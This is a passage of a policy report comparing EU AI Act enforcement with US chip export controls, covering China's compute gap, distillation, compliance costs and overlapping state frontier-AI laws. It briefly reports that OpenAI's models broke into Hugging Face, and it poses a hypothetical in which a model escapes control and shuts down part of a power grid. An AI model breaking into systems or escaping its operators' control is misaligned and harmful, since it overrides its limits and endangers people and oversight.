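If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company, Euractiv reports. By early December the Commission had apparently announced neither a formal investigation nor a fine under these powers. This pace is normal for the Commission. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but took until December 2025 to fine it €120 million. At that pace, the first fine on a model developer would come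 in late 2028, when the model would probably be obsolete.

The AI Office also depends on others to tell it about breaches. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may have been about timing.

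The Commission has since opened three channels for reports, one for the public, one for people who work with model developers, and one for companies that build on a model. The vendor of the CV tool could use the third if the developer of its rented model refused to explain the model's weaknesses. If the Commission opened proceedings on that complaint and then planned to drop them, it would have to let the vendor comment first.

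### What the US has done so far

BIS has a longer enforcement record, although its largest cases are not about AI chips. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei in breach of the foreign direct product rule. Cadence, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Both were established companies that could pay these penalties.

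The AI chip cases mostly involve intermediaries:

- In Texas, a company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, the Justice Department announced in December 2025. Workers had replaced the labels with those of an invented brand.
- In New York, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that many of the servers went on to China, and that the group set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.
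- Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which had gone to Malaysia.

A fourth case, about the Singapore company Megaspeed, has become a political dispute. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after identifying a possible chip diversion. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and in June BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Senior House Democrats have asked whether officials halted the inquiry or handed it over, and have set a 1 December deadline for documents. In its public statement, the Justice Department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

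Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Having few chip makers helps most with this kind of refusal, because one dominant supplier can cut off a customer everywhere without waiting for a trial. It helps much less in identifying which customers to refuse. The Texas and New York cases concerned what happened after the chips had left Nvidia, when many companies could have diverted them. The usual claim about building blocks is therefore right about cutting off new supply but mostly wrong about tracing chips after the sale.

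### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it.

Satellite positioning works badly inside a data centre and is fairly easy to fake. The main alternative is to time a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes:

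shortest possible reply time = 2 × distance ÷ signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres away, could reply in 3 milliseconds. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and put it in a device near the server. Dummy servers would fail the test because they have no key.

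Nvidia objected in August 2025 that building controls into chips would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. The company also had reason to worry about sales, because foreign customers who distrust American chips may buy Chinese ones, and China's internet regulator had just summoned it to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip. The security objection is strong against a "kill switch" that lets someone disable a chip remotely, but weaker against a chip that only signs a number. Nvidia itself later developed optional software that lets customers see where their chips are.

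Many chips already in use may also be unable to run the check securely. Owners can disconnect a data centre from the internet, and many do so for legitimate security reasons. A missing response therefore proves nothing, and BIS still has to send an inspector. But BIS would at least know which site to visit first, which is useful because it has so few people abroad.

Location checks also don't show who is renting a chip, so they would do little to enforce the newest US rule, the November rule limiting who can rent one. Enforcing that limit requires the data centre's customer records. Location checks would, however, help against smuggling of the kind in the Texas case.

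### Challenging a decision

The Commission must send a model developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages before it can impose a fine. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see most of the rest. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

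The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

These rights belong to the company under investigation. The public has not seen the August questions or the list of companies that received them. A researcher would have to ask a particular developer to find out whether it had answered.

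American licensing is more closed. BIS publishes its rules and penalty settlements, but the 2018 Act generally keeps licence applications and decisions confidential. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it tells the applicant and gives its reasons as far as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond, about as long as the European Commission gives a developer, and can appeal a refusal to a senior Commerce official.

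The large difference is in how far a company can challenge a decision. The 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual process for court review of US agencies. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion did in its suit over the June order, but it will struggle to get a judge to consider whether a refusal was simply unreasonable. Civil penalties are easier to challenge because the company can demand a hearing.

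Some of this secrecy is justified. Explaining why BIS refused a sale could reveal what American intelligence knows about the buyer, and applications contain prices and customers' names that competitors would want. But BIS could publish totals by country and type of chip without identifying anyone, so neither reason applies to them.

Exporters also lose a way to find out what the policy is. On 20 November, the day after the new chip rule took effect, President Trump told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", and promised "tremendous penalties". EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. His first remark contradicts the rule's exemption for American cloud companies. Exporters could not look up BIS's recent decisions to judge whether it would follow the rule or the president's remark.

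The EU's safeguards would also be weaker in an emergency. The 21 days for a reply apply before a fine, but the provision on interim measures sets no minimum. If the Commission had shared Washington's fears about Fable 5, it might have been able to block the model in Europe within days. But it would have needed at least preliminary grounds for finding that Anthropic had broken the AI Act, and Anthropic could have challenged the decision in court.

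## What the rules have achieved and cost so far

US controls on AI chips are four years old, long enough for outsiders to estimate some of their effects. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether they reduce harms such as discrimination against job applicants. Evidence on the Act so far concerns its expected costs, its rules for general-purpose models, and what companies have decided not to sell or fund in Europe.

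### China's shortage of computing power

The immediate aim of the chip controls is to limit the computing power China can get. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimated how much power the servers could use from how much heat the equipment could remove. They also identified which Huawei chips were on sale shortly before each building opened. The buildings in operation probably hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together match the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

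The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's total. This compares only two sites, though, and China could in principle make up for smaller data centres by building more of them.

Production figures are a better guide to the whole country. Epoch AI estimates this year's output from the memory supplies available to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips:

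| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip, in H100s | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much work, so its total computing power is under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Much of that total depends on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processors from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year, and estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

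Chinese manufacturers are more optimistic. Iluvatar CoreX says its new chip beats Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But a manufacturer can choose metrics that favor its chip, and a good chip adds little to national capacity until someone can make it in volume. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. That delay is more consistent with a chip shortage than with China having escaped the effects of the controls.

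These figures leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies rent more computing power than Huawei adds in a year. The forecast predates the November rule, which aims to cut off much of this supply.

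### How far behind Chinese models are

The controls are ultimately about advanced AI rather than chips, as CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues, so the quality of Chinese models matters more than the number of processors. American developers have made every record-setting model on Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

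CAISI (2026) found a similar lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The tests that DeepSeek itself had chosen to report suggested about two months. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it is not a neutral judge, but it committed itself to a set of tests beforehand and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check its setup. It also used questions that were not public, which a developer could not easily have trained on. On CAISI's scale, each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, a difference of 460:

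ratio of odds = 3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

Press reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Fortune (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a 2.7 percent gap in March, or 39 points on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. An Arena score has no natural zero, so a percentage of it means little. With a 39-point lead, voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October.

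Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which seemed in July to bring Chinese developers level with American ones, still trails the leading models in some areas. It ranked first for building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated it as a turning point. But The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in a mathematics test on which some American models approached 90 percent. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the best models at cyber operations, which are closer to what national security controls are for. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put it exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

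The gap has since widened on at least one measure. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that in early December the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18 points, up from four in January. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and long tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. By contrast, NDTV reports that a study by the UK's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

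Seven months is a short lag for a country whose main chip designer produces a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fivefold a year, a developer seven months behind still needs about 40% of the compute the leader used. Chinese developers must therefore be making up much of the shortfall in other ways, such as renting chips, concentrating them on a few projects, writing better algorithms, or learning from American models.

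### Whether the controls hold China back or push it forward

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, argues that the controls work. It estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since three million H200s have over three times the processing power of Huawei's output this year. CFR also claims that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold. That is harder to accept, because on Epoch AI's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's.

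The opposing view is that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won by itself. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that the chip shortage also pushes Chinese developers towards efficient open-weight models, and that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said in August 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the curbs, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Those who think the controls make China more self-reliant can reply that thousands of engineers will fix the bugs when they have no alternative.

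Each view may be right about different controls. Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China increases demand for Huawei's, while keeping out lithography machines and memory limits how many Huawei can supply. On the evidence so far, the equipment controls are therefore easier to defend than the chip controls. Someone who expects China to make its own advanced machines by the early 2030s might still think the US is gaining a few years' lead but creating a permanent competitor.

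Settling the dispute requires knowing what China would have done without the controls. China set up its state chip fund in 2014 and Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, so some of the progress since 2022 would have happened anyway. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had told its largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. This suggests that China's drive for self-reliance does not depend on American restrictions, and that lifting them might not restore its dependence on American chips. But with free access to H100s, China might also have built data centres as large as America's, and Huawei might have struggled to find buyers.

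Economists usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing places that had it with similar places that didn't, but no other country is similar enough to China. The controls also kept changing, and smuggling, stockpiles and rented chips weakened them throughout. Even a perfect estimate would give only the effect of the controls as they were, so both sides could still claim that a consistent policy would have proved them right. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025. They did not, according to Epoch AI's index, but that doesn't show whether chips were the reason.

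### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can take very few chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

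Chip controls can do almost nothing about this kind of distillation. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10^18 operations, or less than seven hours on a single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed. But the developer still needs a good model to start from, and training that model takes far more computing power. Distillation also can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do. It works best for passing on particular skills to a smaller model that costs less to run.

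On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

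Some details of the advisory are odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say Moonshot used significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total before K3's release on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used its answers only late in training. Such data might have improved K3's coding, but it can't explain most of what the model can do.

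On 27 July, China's commerce ministry had already cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases as a reason to doubt the accusation (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the advisory, it called distillation a normal and neutral technique, said American companies distil Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. These replies are somewhat inconsistent, because defending distillation as normal practice does not amount to denying it.

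Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the narrow gap between models is weak evidence about whether chip controls failed, and further chip controls would not widen it much. The advisory recommends that developers detect suspicious customers, degrade the answers they get, and share information with one another. These remedies depend on the developers, not on export law. Commerce tried blocking access by nationality in June, for other reasons, and everyone lost access.

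### Lost sales and wary customers

Nvidia's sales of the H20 fell by $4 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and it sold no H20s in China, Geopolitechs reports. But its revenue from data centre processors fell by only 1 percent from the previous quarter and was 50 percent higher than a year before. Losing China costs Nvidia little while other customers buy everything it can make, but would cost it more if demand elsewhere weakened.

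Smaller suppliers may have had a harder time. A 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examined US companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment also declined. They also tended to drop other Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't cover. The study found no sign that they brought production home or moved it to friendly countries.

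The controls have also annoyed allies. The AI Diffusion Rule put ten EU member states among the favoured buyers and left out the other 17. Two European commissioners publicly objected on the day of its release, saying the EU was an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models made no exception for allies and gave every foreign customer a reason to want a second supplier or a model it can run itself. Within weeks, Moonshot had such a model in Kimi K3, whose weights it planned to publish on 27 July.

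It is less clear that customers have moved because of the order. The most quoted usage figure is that Chinese models account for about 41 percent of open-model downloads. Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (2026) attributes it to a report by Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The article appeared on 8 June, four days before the order, so the figure can't reflect a reaction to the order. The figure also counts downloads rather than use, and an automated system may download the same model many times. It excludes closed models, and Huxiu says ChatGPT remains far ahead among consumers worldwide. Price and openness probably explain much of the demand. China's commerce ministry noted in July that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models.

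### What the AI Act may cost

When the European Commission proposed the high-risk rules in 2021, it estimated that the provider of an average system costing €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. By these estimates, the vendor of the CV tool would pay at most €14,500, less than 9 percent of the system's cost.

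A supporting study for the Commission estimated €29,277, or 17 percent, for a company that did none of the required work already. The Commission's figure is lower partly because the Commission counted oversight as the deployer's cost and assumed that developers do some testing and documentation anyway. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Several of the researchers who wrote the study replied that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total. They were right, and the €31 billion estimate is not reliable.

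The study's estimate for quality management is more worrying, at €193,000 to €330,000 for a new system of procedures, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Most makers of medical devices already have such a system. A company with twenty high-risk products could spread the initial cost at about €10,000 to €17,000 each, but a start-up that sells only a CV tool might spend more on its procedures than on the tool. The Act lets the smallest companies use simpler procedures, which should reduce the cost, though nobody has measured by how much. All of these figures are forecasts for a draft law, made before the EU added the rules for general-purpose models and before anyone knew what the technical standards would require.

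### What has changed for general-purpose models

The Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, so their behaviour should show some effects. Signatories of the Code of Practice's safety chapter now need a written safety framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own. The frameworks therefore can't be credited to the Act, though the Code makes such promises harder to drop quietly.

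The public summary of training data is a better test, because few developers had published anything similar before. The results so far are poor, since some of the developers the AI Office questioned in August 2026 had still not published one.

Developers did not become more open in general either. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index gave major developers an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and added some secretive companies for 2025, so the scores are not fully comparable. The Act also sends most documentation to officials and business customers, so an index of public information will miss it.

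### Delayed products and missing investment

Several companies have delayed AI products in Europe, but the best-known cases involved laws other than the AI Act. Apple kept its AI features off EU iPhones until April 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. Meta postponed its AI assistant after the Irish data protection authority objected to the company's plan to train on users' posts. Meta also withheld some image-reading models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, before any of the AI Act's duties applied. The Act may add to that unpredictability. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause because its rules were unclear.

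The Act's effect on investment is even harder to judge. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. The UK has left the EU and has no AI Act, yet it attracted a twenty-fourth of the American total with an economy about an eighth the size. Having no such law is evidently not enough to attract American levels of investment. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raises 5 percent of the world's venture capital, against 52 percent for the US, and that its companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Draghi also blamed overlapping digital rules, which partly supports the Act's critics. But Europe was already behind in large models when the Commission proposed the Act.

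There is better evidence that an earlier EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reduced the number of new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied Google's app store before and after the law took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the rate of new launches fell by half. Some of the missing apps may have been intrusive products that the law was meant to discourage, but Janssen and colleagues concluded that consumers lost useful products too. Researchers could make a similar comparison for hiring software from 2028. Vendors that launch before December 2027 to use the exemption for existing systems will distort the comparison by raising the number of new products just before the rules apply and lowering it just after.

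## Where the two approaches overlap and duplicate

A company's compliance costs also depend on how much work it has to repeat for different authorities. Two rules can relate to each other in four ways:

- They impose the same duty twice. California and New York each require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework on the same ten topics.
- They need the same evidence in different forms. One test of a model's hacking ability can support a confidential report to the EU's AI Office and a public summary in California.
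- They conflict, so a company can't fully obey both. The AI Act requires the vendor of a hiring tool to look for bias, but EU data protection law generally forbids it to process the data on ethnicity that it may need.
- They complement each other. The AI Act makes model developers explain their models' limits to companies that build on them, and the hiring vendor needs that explanation to meet its own duties.

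Different kinds of overlap need different remedies, though companies tend to call them all duplication. Lawmakers can drop a repeated duty and lose little. Where two authorities need the same evidence, a common format would help more than repeal. If two duties conflict, lawmakers need to add an exception, such as the one that lets vendors process sensitive data to test for bias. If two duties complement each other, repealing one leaves a gap.

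### One model in Europe and America

Suppose a developer in San Francisco, with annual revenue over $500 million, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and plans to release the model in Europe and the United States in March 2028. By then, three state laws on frontier models will fully apply, unless they change.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor do not apply until 2028. All three laws use SB 53's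 thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Their shared definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect created a national standard.

In order of time, the developer faces these duties:

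| When | What the developer must do | Work that can serve twice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the training run | Notify the European Commission; file ownership statements in New York and Illinois and pay towards each regulator's costs | Ownership details, in the two states |
| Before release | Adopt a safety framework under the EU Code and all three state laws | Most of the framework |
| Every three months or on another schedule | Send all three states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The summary |
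| Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Optionally, give the US government access for classified cyber tests | Almost nothing |
| At release | Send the AI Office a model report; publish a transparency report for the states; provide the EU's technical, copyright and training-data documents | Test results, but not the copyright policy or training summary |
| After an incident | Report to the AI Office and the states, by different deadlines | The facts, and often the text |
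| Every year | Review the framework; undergo an outside audit for Illinois | The audit, as supporting evidence elsewhere |

Export controls add little to this list. If the developer trains in Texas, it needs no export licence for its chips. It also needs no licence to copy the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt, because the US control list has had no entry for weights since November 2026. But Commerce could still send the developer a letter like the one that restricted Anthropic's models in June.

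The framework is the clearest example of a duty that both states impose, and one of the easiest to meet twice. California's law, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a framework written for New York should satisfy California too. Both states also accept a transparency report inside a system card, the long document that most leading developers already publish with a new model.

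The testing requirements overlap less closely. The state laws require the developer to publish its method for assessing catastrophic risk and summarise the results, but they don't prescribe particular tests.

| Danger to assess | EU Code | State laws | US voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human supervision | Yes |
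| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Yes | Only where it could lead to a catastrophe, for example through unsupervised extortion | No |

A developer could run most of these tests once and write up the results for Brussels and the three states. The American review is the exception, because the government uses its own classified tests. Those tests may well repeat work the developer has already done, but they are useful as an independent check.

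### Reporting an incident

Suppose the model escapes its operator's control in May 2028 and shuts down part of a power grid, and a hospital patient dies. Under the EU Code, the developer has two days to make a first report to the AI Office. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. If more deaths are imminent, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state reports need only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could write one page within two days and send it to the AI Office and all three states.

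Deciding which incidents to report would be harder. A company that has signed the Code must tell the AI Office within five days if a thief copies its weights, even if nobody is hurt. None of the three state laws requires a report in that case, because they count stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results. OpenAI reportedly notified the EU when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a similar break-in would probably not have to be reported under the state laws unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. A company can't simply send California its European reports, because California defines a reportable incident differently.

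California and New York have both prepared for an equivalent federal duty. Under SB 53, California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A developer that chooses to follow those rules then also complies with California's reporting section, but breaks California law if it fails to meet them. It does not have to send California copies of its federal reports. New York has a similar clause but, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, still requires copies.

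In Illinois, a federal standard would also have to require outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The version passed by the state Senate, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer. It gives them access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require them to read these on its premises. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. This complements the model tests, since a company can plan good tests and fail to run them.

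All these clauses recognise federal rules only. Meeting the EU's stricter deadline doesn't release a developer from reporting to any of the states.

### The same model in a hiring tool

The vendor of the CV tool now builds its product on the new model and sells it in Europe and the United States. From December 2027, the vendor has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The developer's tests for weapons and cyberattacks are of almost no use to the vendor, because they don't measure whether the model scores women lower than men. The vendor does need the developer's account of the model's training data and known weaknesses. The rules for the model and for the hiring tool therefore mostly complement each other.

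American rules on the same use add more repetition. Since July 2023 New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to disclose their use of AI. California's employment regulations have applied to automated decision systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep related records for four years.

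For a tool that gives scores, the New York City audit compares how often each group scores above the median. Suppose the vendor tests it on 500 men and 500 women, and 300 of the men but only 200 of the women score above the median for all 1,000:

impact ratio for women = 40% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.67

New York City sets no pass mark, but US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The vendor can put the same calculation in its technical documentation for the EU, but it will probably need different data, because the AI Act requires test data that fit the people the tool will assess and the place where it will be used. Applicants in New York may not resemble applicants for warehouse jobs in Poland, and American racial categories don't match the ethnic groups that face discrimination there.

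In Europe the vendor can assess its own hiring tool, but New York City requires an independent auditor. The vendor can use the New York audit as evidence in Europe, but its European self-assessment doesn't meet New York's requirement.

Colorado's 2024 law would have come closest to the AI Act's high-risk duties. It required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements. The change reduced the overlap with the AI Act, but it also removed protection for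 Colorado residents. A vendor that also sells in Europe saves little, while a competitor that sells only in Colorado may now do much less testing.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Curl and Rozenshtein report that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The Trump administration has tried to limit such laws without a statute. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

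EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. Its argument is strong on the executive order, because a president can direct federal lawyers and, within limits, federal money, but can't repeal state legislation. Courts decide whether an existing federal statute overrides a particular state rule. By late November, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a ruling.

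Congress clearly has the power to preempt the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those on AI development. The two members also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, protections for minors and state rules for deployers and users.

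The bill nearly divides the work by layer, with Congress regulating models and the states regulating uses. That would suit the example fairly well, because the developer could write one federal incident report instead of three state ones, and New York City could keep its hiring audits. But there would be disputes over the boundary, because the vendor of the CV tool also develops software. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the protections for privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

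In November Trahan called for the federal rules to be a floor, so that states could keep more protective rules but not weaker ones. This would preserve Illinois's audits if the federal ones were weaker, but it would remove less duplication than a single national rule. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. For example, New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but California protects whistleblowers and New York's act does not. A Democratic majority takes over the House in January, so a federal floor has a better chance than it did in June.

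### Overlaps within EU law

The AI Act applies on top of older EU laws, and its drafters tried to limit repetition. The maker of software that looks for tumours must comply with both the Act and the rules for medical devices, but it can keep one technical file, go through one assessment and sign one declaration for both. The assessment body still has more to check, because device law covers the risk to patients in general while the AI Act adds specific requirements on matters such as training data and logs.

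The Digital Omnibus went further for machinery. Machinery makers should have a single set of rules to follow once the EU adds AI requirements to the machinery rules. The Omnibus also removed some duplicate supervision by putting the AI Office in charge when one company makes both a model and the product built on it. It left most of the overlap with data protection law in place.

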